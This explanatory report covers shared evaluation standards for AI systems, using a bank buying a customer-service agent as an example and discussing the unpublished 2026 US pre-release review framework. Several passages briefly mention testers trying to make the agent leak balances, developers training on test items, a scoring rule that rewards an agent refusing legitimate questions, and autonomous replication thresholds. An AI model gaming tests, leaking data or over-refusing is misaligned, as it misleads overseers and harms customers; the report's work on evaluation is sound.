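# Shared evaluation standards for AI systems: what developers and deployers need to know in advance, and who should set them

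## Evaluations, standards, audits and accreditation: the terms and the actors

Evaluation standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are agreed documents that set out what to test in an AI model or system, how to run the test and how to report the result, sometimes with a pass mark. They mainly concern developers and deployers. Developers build AI models and systems, which governments, customers and outside researchers test. Deployers use AI systems in their own work or services. Many lack the staff and access to test those systems in depth, so they rely on others' reports.

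Outside checks are routine for consumer products, company accounts and food. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these. The vocabulary for such checks comes partly from machine-learning research, which uses terms such as "benchmark" and "evaluation", and partly from product safety and trade, which use "certification" and "accreditation". The two sets of terms don't match well, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) staff paper *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) notes that people use some of the key terms inconsistently even within AI.

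### A customer-service agent and the bank that buys it

Suppose a software company (the developer) has built a customer-service agent, an AI system that answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and takes some actions by itself, such as blocking a lost card. A bank (the deployer) wants to buy it. The bank's managers want to know how often the agent gets a fee wrong, whether a caller can talk it into revealing someone else's balance, and whether the developer will find and repair faults after the sale.

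The company can answer these questions itself, but it has a product to sell. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the official vocabulary of two international standards organisations, calls such self-checks first-party activity. They remain first-party if the company hires a consultant who works under its control. Checks by the bank are second-party, because the bank has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the company and has no such interest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) designs its assessment process around a third party to prevent conflicts of interest.

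Assurance means measuring a system or organisation against stated criteria and reporting the result to people who rely on it. An assurance provider is a body, independent of both developer and deployer, that tests, audits or certifies. A bank deciding whether to buy a customer-service agent can draw on the work of several bodies. A standard-setting body, which may be a formal standards organisation, a government institute or an industry group, writes an evaluation standard for such agents. An accreditation body examines an assurance provider and confirms that it is competent and impartial enough to apply the standard. The provider tests the agent, examines the seller's records and writes a report, which the bank uses to make its decision.

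This saves the bank a lot of work. It does not repeat the tests, because it trusts the provider, and it does not investigate the provider, because the accreditation body has already done so. Somebody has to check the accreditation body too. Under the UK legal arrangements listed in the Department for Business and Trade's guidance page *Accreditation*, the government regularly monitors the national accreditation body, which also undergoes regular peer evaluation. A weakness anywhere in the chain still affects the bank, which is badly placed to notice it. For example, if the standard omits attempts to extract other customers' data, an honest and competent provider can follow it exactly and the bank will learn nothing about that risk.

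Software companies often build their agents on a language model from a larger AI developer. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

The bank also cannot hand over all of the work. NIST separates verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the needs of a particular use. An assurance provider can verify the agent from the company's documents, but validating it requires knowledge of the bank's products, customers and rules. The developer of a model seldom knows how the user will employ it, and the user lacks the developer's technical insight.

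### Benchmarks, evaluation standards and pass marks

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. For the bank, a benchmark could be five hundred written customer enquiries with a rule for marking each reply right or wrong.

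Evaluation terms vary in meaning, so readers of evaluation reports need to check how each report uses them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI institutes that publishes advice for evaluators. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole series, and adds in a footnote that others call the single set a benchmark and the whole activity an evaluation.

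An evaluation standard can specify how to test a system without supplying the test questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing and standards office within NIST, released a draft of this kind in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says the draft covers practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator could follow those practices with many different benchmarks. A standard for customer-service agents might likewise require questions about fees and attempts to extract private data, but leave the assessor to write them. It might also require realistic conversations, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that tests of a customer-facing application should approximate real use in format, style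 and difficulty.

Scores on the same questions are not comparable unless assessors follow common rules for running the test. One assessor may let the agent search the bank's fee schedule and give it plenty of computing time, while another submits only the question and records the first reply. These assessors differ in elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or computing time. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak.

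A developer that sees the questions in advance can train its system on them, which distorts scores in the opposite direction. A held-out test guards against this by keeping the tasks secret from the developers being tested. NIST opened a programme of this kind in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) says that volunteers submit models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment. The initial tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not banking.

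A measurement method also doesn't determine what result is good enough. If the agent answers 10 of the 500 enquiries wrongly, its error rate is 2%, but whether a bank should tolerate that depends on how much harm the errors do and who bears it. A threshold is the result at which a consequence follows, such as extra safeguards, a delayed release or, in this case, a refusal to buy.

Many standards for measuring risk do not set a threshold for acceptable risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, found in *Role of Standards* (2024) that technical standards organisations hesitate to settle questions of values and may not be equipped to do so. Standards without thresholds go out of date less quickly, but the agency warned that customers cannot infer from compliance with them that the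 risks have been managed acceptably. Standards also differ in whether they contain requirements, which use "shall", or guidelines, which use "should" or "may" and do not amount to a compliance regime.

Even with a pass mark, a tester needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the bank sets its limit at a 3% error rate. Ten errors in 500 enquiries are consistent with a true rate of about 1.1% to 3.6%, by the usual 95% confidence interval (assuming the enquiries are a random sample of those the agent will meet). The agent passes if the rule compares the measured 2% with the limit, but fails if the whole interval must lie below it. Testing laboratories in other fields are familiar with this problem. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), from an American accreditation body, says that a laboratory reporting a pass or a fail must use a defined decision rule that accounts for measurement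 uncertainty.

### Testing the product and auditing the company

To test the agent, an assessor sends it enquiries following a set procedure and measures the replies. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria, and it covers an organisation's practices as well as its models. The software company's auditor might read its fault reports, interview its engineers and find out who can change the agent's instructions. Test results may be part of the evidence.

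One reason to want both a test and an audit is that a test result can go out of date. *Accredited Conformity Assessments* (2022), from UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, limits what an accredited test shows to a single object at the time of testing. The software company may update its agent a week later. An audit of how the company approves and checks updates gives the bank some reason for confidence in the next version, though much less than a fresh test would.

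People who want outside scrutiny of AI disagree about whether to focus on the company or the model. Brundage and colleagues favour examining the whole company because they argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, so even rigorous tests of an isolated model leave much out. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations, emphasises the model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In several US proposals, these organisations are private bodies that government would license to assess AI developers or systems. Fathom wants them to examine models with their own tools, and calls this "an independent crash-test of the product" in contrast to an audit of paperwork. The bank has reason to want both kinds of evidence, since a well-run company can sell a poor agent, and a good test result may be luck if the company is badly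 run.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals that would divide the work differently, with a single testing body, a government office that approves systems before release, or outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

The word "audit" alone guarantees little. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of documents on AI audits, applies three conditions that an audit ought to meet: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and evaluation of risks at the level of the whole system. More than half of the documents do not specify the auditor's role. Some of this vagueness may be because over 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals. Still, a bank that reads "independently audited" in a sales brochure should ask who did the audit and what standard they used.

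Some standards apply to a company's management and not to any model. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known example in AI, covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its agent misquotes fees, because the certifier has assessed how the company manages its work, not the agent's answers. UKAS's *Choosing A Supplier* (2022) likewise cautions that a certificate for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, does not show that a testing firm has the technical competence to produce valid results.

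### Certification, accreditation and the system behind other products

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is a recognised authority's formal statement that an assurance provider is competent and impartial for a defined scope of work. In the bank's case, a certificate would cover the agent or the company that built it, and accreditation would cover the firm that issued the certificate. The Department for Business and Trade calls accreditation "checking the checkers". People confuse the two terms outside AI as well. FM Business Daily's *Accreditation vs certification* (2026) reports that people in UK construction frequently use them interchangeably.

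For an ordinary product such as a fire extinguisher, a laboratory discharges samples and measures how they perform. A certification body reviews the findings and certifies that the design meets the safety standard. Years later, an inspector checks that an extinguisher installed in an office is still fit for use. An accreditation body can assess each of these organisations against an international standard: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for certifiers of products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies. ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies themselves. All four standards belong to the ISO/IEC 17000 family, which is named after its vocabulary document. ISO's introductory page *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Under mutual recognition agreements, one jurisdiction accepts test results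 or certificates issued by bodies in another, so exporters do not have to repeat the same tests.

A certificate has limits even when every body behind it is accredited. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, it gives assurance that a product met the specified requirements, but it is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. The issuer may repeat its checks at intervals, a practice called surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. Occasional checks are enough for an extinguisher because it changes slowly, but they may not be enough for the bank's agent, which could behave differently after any software update.

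### What the developer and the deployer each need

Much of this chain is still being developed for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and described the quality of what they sold as unclear. Certifications of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) likewise found the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc. Accreditation schemes specific to AI are recent.

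This hurts both developers and deployers. NTIA wrote that under-developed standards leave companies uncertain how to comply and give their customers less assurance. A developer needs to know, early enough to prepare, which tests its system will face, how assessors will run them and what result will be good enough, while a deployer needs to know whose report to trust. A published list of tests would help the software company plan its work, but would give the bank no evidence that a particular assessor had run them properly. Accreditation could provide that evidence, but the company would still have to guess which tests to prepare for if every accredited assessor chose different ones.

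## What developers need to know before testing begins

A developer needs to know in advance what the tests are, how assessors will run them and what the pass mark is. It also needs to know whether the rules cover its system, what access the testers need and how long the process takes. A published specification can provide this information while the design is still easy to change.

### What a specification should contain

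A specification should define the systems it covers precisely enough that a developer can tell on its own whether the rules apply. Vague terms can go undefined for years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations, points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed it.

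The definition should also state what counts as part of the system. In response to a December 2023 request, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, advised NIST to evaluate a system together with every tool and kind of access it could realistically have. In the bank example, a test of the language model alone could not show whether the agent leaks balances, because the model would have no access to customer accounts.

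The developer then needs to know which properties the testers will measure. "Security" is too vague to guide the design. A specification could instead name the tendency of the bank's agent to reveal one customer's balance to another, and describe who might try to cause this and how. Apollo Research calls such a description a threat model, and warns that evaluators without one may measure the wrong property.

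For each property, the specification can name a particular test or describe a family of tests, such as "at least 300 simulated calls in which the caller impersonates a customer". Describing a family lets the developer prepare without seeing the questions. The specification should also state how many wordings of each question the testers will try. Small changes in wording can greatly change a language model's answers, so Apollo Research recommends averaging over several versions with similar meanings.

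How testers elicit a system's behavior can decide whether it passes. Suppose 1 in 200 attempts to extract private data succeeds with the agent's filter on, and 30 in 200 succeed with it off. If the limit is 1%, the agent passes with the filter (0.5%) and fails without it (15%). Testers may have good reason to switch safeguards off, to see what a model could do if someone got around them. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with developers allow this for tests of national security risks. The specification should state whether safeguards are on or off, and fix the tools, the number of attempts and the computing time, so that the developer can run a similar test in-house and get roughly the same result.

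A threshold is useful to a developer only if the developer also knows what happens when it is crossed. If more than 1% of the attempts succeed, the developer might have to add safeguards, postpone the launch by a month or withdraw the product. It would spend very different amounts to avoid each of these outcomes.

Developers need to know who will test the system so they can check for conflicts of interest and arrange contracts and security. They also need to know what access the testers require, because some kinds take a lot of work to prepare. Testers who only type questions into a finished product need little help, but examining a model's internal workings requires engineers, computing time and protection against theft of the model.

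To plan a launch, the developer also needs to know when testing will start, how long it can take and what happens if the testers are late. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. This protects the launch date, but the institute points out that the testing requirement would then be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

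Confidentiality protects both developers and testers. The developer wants to know who will see its model and trade secrets, and whether the testers will publish the results. The testers may need to hide some of their methods. Apollo Research argues that red-teaming, in which testers actively search for dangerous behaviour, works only if the developer does not know the methods, because a developer that knows them may optimise for passing, even unconsciously. A specification can at least state which parts of the test are secret, so that nobody mistakes the published part for the whole.

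A retesting rule should state which changes to a system invalidate an earlier result. The software company should not have to pay for another evaluation after correcting a spelling mistake in its agent's instructions, but it should not be able to keep the old result after replacing the underlying language model. A reasonable rule for the bank's agent might require a retest when the company changes the model or gives the agent a new power, such as making payments.

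Notice of changes to the specification matters most to developers whose products take longest to build. A company that has spent six months building to one limit can lose much of that work if a stricter limit takes effect the week before launch. A fixed notice period prevents this, but it also slows the response to a newly discovered danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes an exception that would let the government intervene under an emergency power when an imminent threat arises before the standards can address it, subject to prompt court review.

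### The unpublished US review framework

The US government has not publicly answered most of these questions about its review process for advanced AI models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to the most capable ones.

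A draft in May allowed up to 90 days of that early access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", who get it early partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public launch may come later than the release to these partners.

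In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release timelines and to prepare for the classified benchmarking. Developers probably can't do much to prepare for the benchmarking without learning what the benchmarks contain. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has public criteria for sorting systems by risk, as the law firm Cooley notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

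Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and did not publish it. Some of its contents are known from the order and from people at White House meetings who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). For a developer outside the process, the public information amounts to this:

| What a developer needs to know | What is public |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either term (Axios) |
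| Properties tested | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Test or family of tests | Classified |
| Elicitation conditions | Not published |
| Threshold and consequence | Threshold classified; a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model", which the developer can submit for review |
| Who tests | Officials from several agencies (Axios); the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered |
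| Access | Models kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them (Axios) |
| Duration | Up to 30 days |
| Confidentiality | The order calls for protections; their terms are not published |
| Retest triggers | Not published |
| Notice of changes | Not published |

The threshold in the order determines which models the government wants to examine. It is not a pass mark, and the order cannot be used to authorize compulsory licensing. Still, a developer might reasonably want to dispute a designation, and it has no public criterion to cite. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds that the NSA's director has a role in both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it.

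Some developers know much more than the table shows. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they had recently renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Semafor reported in August that the new framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, these five companies have already had practice with the test, while their competitors cannot read about it. Other developers could once learn something from CAISI's public reports, but administration officials told CAISI to pause them while agencies carried out the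 order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Accounts of who saw the framework differ. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but Semafor wrote that these companies had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" at that briefing. A month later, Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the discussions. Both reports could be accurate if only a few small companies attended. The secrecy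 may hurt the framework, as people in the industry told Semafor that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president in a letter to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and disadvantage smaller and open-source labs.

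The White House has given little public explanation for not publishing its rules for AI model release. One official told Axios in August that just because the rules were unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". More detailed reasons emerged from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed on 1 September and describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

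On 30 October the government told the group that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security" and also cited a 2015 cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of official deliberations. Another 28 records identify for AI companies the trusted partners that may have early access to a model. The government wants to protect these records because it drew the names from confidential customer lists.

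As of early November, the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. A White House accord in late September did not change this. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies committed to independent audits and internal controls under the accord.

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a process secret. A list of trusted partners could show attackers which organisations hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. Government testing is also valuable partly because it can draw on classified intelligence, and OpenAI lists access to this intelligence among the capabilities that no private company can replicate. Tests built on it will often have to stay classified too. These reasons apply much less to the length of a review, the rules for handling a developer's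 model or the changes that require a retest. The government says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. Outsiders cannot check this without the text, but the claim is surprising because officials have already explained the document to several competing companies.

### Does predictability help?

The argument for publishing requirements in advance depends on four claims, each partly true: companies can build to a known target, they all face the same test, small companies don't have to negotiate their own terms, and officials can't make up requirements as they go.

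Apollo Research told NIST that clear standards make investments less risky, help businesses plan how to bring products to market and spare them costly changes to finished products. Apollo sells evaluations, so it stood to gain from such standards, but its reasoning is sound for faults that a developer knows how to fix. The software company can add a privacy filter if it learns about the privacy test early enough. Dangerous capabilities are harder to plan for, because a developer often cannot predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer who knows the threshold still won't know how to keep the model below it, but will know which safeguards to have ready.

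Developers may face different tests even when the standard is published, because assessors may differ in how they elicit a model's capabilities. If a government makes a separate agreement with each developer, access and testing conditions can also differ, and nobody outside the agreements can compare them.

A published specification saves small companies the cost of finding out what the rules are, which large companies can cover more easily with lawyers and staff in Washington. Small companies still have to pay for the evaluation itself. A $200,000 evaluation would take 10% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $2 million, but only 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion. Known requirements can therefore favour incumbents, especially if the incumbents helped to write them. A specification can reduce this problem by exempting systems that pose little risk or by scaling the tests to the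 risk.

Secret requirements seem likely to favour incumbents more than published ones would. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies know the rules while their competitors must guess. The US framework probably affects fewer small companies than this argument suggests. According to Axios, it excludes open models, and many companies with less advanced systems are likely to fall outside it. A company that is building a closed model close to the frontier and has had no briefing has the most to lose, because it cannot tell whether its next model will qualify for review or what the review would involve.

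The claim that published rules stop officials from improvising is the weakest of the four. In June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which in effect took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. The Brennan Center (2026) called the restriction on Fable 5 chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. A published test would not have prevented the restrictions, because export controls are a separate power. The June order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, so a company whose review took 45 days could not sue under it. Published rules restrain officials only if the law makes them binding and limits the other powers officials could use instead. Removing every such power would be unwise, since a new model may be dangerous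 in a way no standard covers. The emergency power that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would let officials respond to such a danger, and a court could check whether the emergency was real.

A published requirement can also set the wrong target. The benchmarking in the June order covers only cyber capabilities, while companies' own safety policies cover a wider range of dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes capability thresholds for cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, autonomous replication (a model copying itself and operating without human help) and the automation of AI research. A developer that put all its effort into the government's target could neglect the other three. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has published the objection that the US framework does not seem to address many of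 the core concerns about AI safety. That judgement relies on leaks, and publishing the framework would let critics check it before developers spend years building to the framework.

Minimum compliance is a harder problem. Once a company knows that 1% is good enough, it has little reason to spend more to reach 0.1%, and it may train for the test without making the product any safer. Secret test items make it harder to train for the test, but they don't give the company a reason to go beyond 1%. That may not matter if 1% is safe enough. If it isn't, the threshold is wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns of a worse outcome, in which a badly designed system of outside assessment protects AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company could answer complaints about a harmful product by pointing to the test it had passed.

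### New York City's hiring law

Companies can also avoid a published requirement by deciding that it does not apply to them. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires audits of certain automated hiring tools. Unlike the federal framework, the law is public, but employers could decide for themselves whether their tools were covered. The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

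Self-assessment of this kind makes a law very hard to enforce. Suppose a law requires audits only for tools with a large influence on hiring decisions, and two employers buy the same program to score job applications. One rejects everybody below a certain score, while the other has recruiters read every application and glance at the score afterwards. The law might reasonably cover the first employer and exempt the second, but an outsider sees only that both use the program and, if neither has an audit, cannot tell which has broken the law. An employer that doesn't want to pay for an audit can also describe its recruiters' habits in whatever way keeps it exempt.

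A specification can close much of this gap by basing coverage on facts that others can verify, such as whether an employer uses a scoring program at all. That would also cover some tools with little influence on decisions, and their owners would pay for audits of limited value. Alternatively, the specification could keep the narrower definition and require every employer that claims an exemption to file its reasons with the regulator, which could inspect a sample.

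## Choosing who writes the standards

The loophole in New York City's law was a drafting choice, and whoever drafts an evaluation standard makes many such choices. Writing a standard involves four jobs: naming the risk, designing the test, setting the threshold, and revising all of these as the technology changes. One body could do all four, but they require different knowledge and authority, so it often makes sense to divide them.

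### Four jobs for different bodies

The people who deal with the bank's customers are best placed to name the risks of its customer-service agent. Bank staff know which fees confuse callers, and a financial regulator knows which mistakes lead to complaints. AI specialists working alone might list many ways to hack the agent but forget the customers who speak little English. Newer dangers are harder to list. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI or how they might arise.

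Designing the test takes technical skill. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, breaks this job into steps: describing how the harm could occur, turning that description into questions a test can answer, collecting the tasks, choosing an elicitation method and writing the scoring criteria. Whoever interprets the result later may need to know a lot about these steps, so people who divide the job need to keep good records.

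Experts can settle most disputes about method with evidence. Suppose one expert wants 300 simulated calls to find out how often the agent leaks a balance, and another wants 3,000. If 1% of the calls produce a leak, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 2.9% with 300 calls and 0.7% to 1.4% with 3,000. The experts can then weigh the extra precision against the cost of running more calls.

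They can't settle the threshold this way. Suppose the agent answers a million enquiries a year and gets the fee wrong in 2% of them, and the developer could halve that rate for $400,000. That would prevent 10,000 errors in the first year, at $40 each. An economist can estimate what a wrong fee costs the average customer, but has no special authority to decide how much loss a bank may impose on its customers to save itself money. This is why, as NTIA found, technical standards organisations hesitate to settle such questions.

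Methods also involve some value judgements. A scoring rule that counts every refusal to answer as safe will favour an agent that refuses too often and leaves customers' legitimate questions unanswered. But these judgements are narrower, and test designers can write them down for others to challenge.

The same distinction applies to revisions. If a test question ends up on the internet, the people who designed the test can replace it without asking anyone. But a proposal to raise the permitted leak rate from 1% to 2% should go back to whoever had the authority to set the original rate.

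### Standards organisations, government institutes and industry groups

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee of national standards bodies. A member proposes a project, a working group writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote before publication. A draft passes the main vote if two thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process typically takes about three years. The experts who write the drafts are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time, so a large company can take part more easily than a consumer group.

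In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's own standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the EU AI Act. They missed the April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 they agreed to let some of the delayed drafts skip a final vote, and aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. The delay matters because a company that follows a standard accepted by the Commission is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. Without the standard, the company has to work out for itself how to comply.

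AI changes a lot in three years. Cyberattack tasks that a committee began compiling in 2023 would have been far too easy for AI systems by 2026. Formal organisations are better suited to standardising things that change slowly, such as vocabulary, test report formats and procedures for managing a company's AI work.

Government institutes can move faster and can use classified information. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test advanced models mainly by agreement with developers, while the European Commission's AI Office also enforces the law on general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the AI Office's code of practice for these models in under a year, with comments from about a thousand participants.

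These institutes are independent of developers but still subject to political pressure. Administration officials, for example, told CAISI's staff to pause their public reports. The institutes' budgets can also shrink. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that relying on one institute for all tests would create a single point of failure, and they want a variety of outside evaluators funded by several sources.

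Industry groups know the models best. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. Its members are few enough to agree on a method in a few months, but they would be writing tests for their own products. MLCommons has a wider membership that includes academics. Its AILuminate benchmark (2024) tests chatbots with 24,000 prompts, half of them kept hidden, in twelve hazard categories. Most of its grades compare a chatbot's rate of bad answers with that of existing models. A technical body can calculate such a grade without deciding how much risk is acceptable, but a buyer learns only that the chatbot is about as safe as others.

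A fourth possibility is for private verifiers to write their own tests to meet a goal set by law. The candidates compare roughly as follows:

| | Formal standards organisations | Government institutes | Industry groups | Private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About three years | Months to a year | Months | Months, once licensed |
| Expertise | Broad, but dependent on volunteers | Strong on national security; hard to match company pay | Deepest knowledge of the models | Varies by firm |
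| Secret information | Little | State secrets, plus what developers share | Members' own secrets | What developers must show them |
| Independence from developers | Mixed | High | Low | Depends on who chooses and pays them |
| Legitimacy | High: open procedure and national votes | High if the rules are public | Low outside the industry | Comes from the law and the licence |
| Who pays | Participants | Taxpayers | Members | Usually the developers they assess |

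No candidate does well in every row. An industry group might design a good test of privacy leaks within months, but a bank's customers have no reason to accept the group's view of how many leaks are tolerable.

### Can a company's own test be a standard?

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI companies' tests carry the authority of a standards process they have not gone through. Drawing on NIST's definition, they emphasise that a standard is technical and rests on consensus among experts in the subject, often reached through a recognised body. A company's evaluation is technical, but a handful of its engineers may have written it alone. When companies and officials describe such evaluations in the language of standards, the public may assume that experts have already agreed on them.

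Involving subject experts matters as much as agreeing on standards. When GPT-4 passed the bar exam, the headlines implied something about its ability to practise law, which is a different activity from taking an exam. Likewise, an AI company that publishes tests for privacy, bias or election misinformation presents its engineers as authorities on those subjects. Abdu and Jacobs say this moves decisions away from regulators and specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection.

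Suppose the software company publishes a "Banking Agent Safety Standard" made up of its own 500 enquiries, and its agent scores 98%. The score may be accurate, but no bank, regulator or customer has agreed that these enquiries cover the mistakes that matter, and the company could have left out enquiries its agent gets wrong.

One argument for company-made tests is that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out. A company's engineers know how to get the best performance out of their model, and they can work on it before anyone else has access. A test that outsiders wrote without their help might badly underestimate a dangerous model. Company employees also sit on formal standards committees, so their involvement alone can't disqualify a test.

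This is a good argument for letting companies help design tests. It doesn't support letting them set the threshold, because knowing how a model works doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk other people should bear. It also doesn't justify treating a company's test as a standard before others have examined it. To make that examination easier, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to publish reports on the evaluations they develop and to register certain safety evaluations before running them. Registration would prevent companies from dropping tests that went badly without anyone noticing.

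### Matching the author to the test

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four approaches to developing an evaluation:

- **A government institute writes it alone.** This protects secrets and keeps developers at a distance, but it is expensive and does little to build up outside expertise.
- **The institute hires experts to write it jointly.** The institute gains specialist knowledge and can still use classified material, at the price of more coordination.
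- **Third parties write it with grants from an institute or an AI company.** Several groups can try experimental methods and repeat each other's work, but the public body has less control over quality.
- **An AI company writes it, voluntarily or because the law requires it.** This is cheap and draws on a lot of expertise, but the company has an interest in a test that its model will pass.

They say there are nine criteria for choosing who writes a standard, but they describe only eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the subject expertise is, whether the work needs secret information, how urgent the test is, and how much it matters that the author has an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the author needs, what the work costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily a public body can verify that the test works.

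The criteria are applied in two steps. The first is to rule out any body that lacks the expertise, clearance, access or money to write the test. The second is to choose the most suitable of the rest, based on which would be fastest and most efficient, and which are independent enough given the stakes. If a capable author's interests differ from the public's, the choice also depends on whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how long that would take.

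One of their examples is a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for developing advanced biological weapons. The testers try to defeat the model's safeguards with extensive access to its inner workings. Accuracy in customer service is not among their examples, but the same criteria apply to it:

| Criterion | Instructions for advanced biological weapons | Fee errors by the bank's agent |
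|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Rare | Common in banks and consumer groups |
| Secret information | Possibly classified | Little; invented accounts can replace real ones |
| Urgency | High if current models might already help | Moderate |
| Incentives | Victims are mostly outsiders to the sale | The bank loses customers over errors, so its interests partly match theirs |
| Access to the model | Extensive | Ordinary use |
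| Cost | High | Low |
| Technical skill | High | Modest |
| Verification | Hard for anyone without clearance | Easy: compare the answers with the fee schedule |
| Suitable author | A government institute | An industry group or third party, working with banks |

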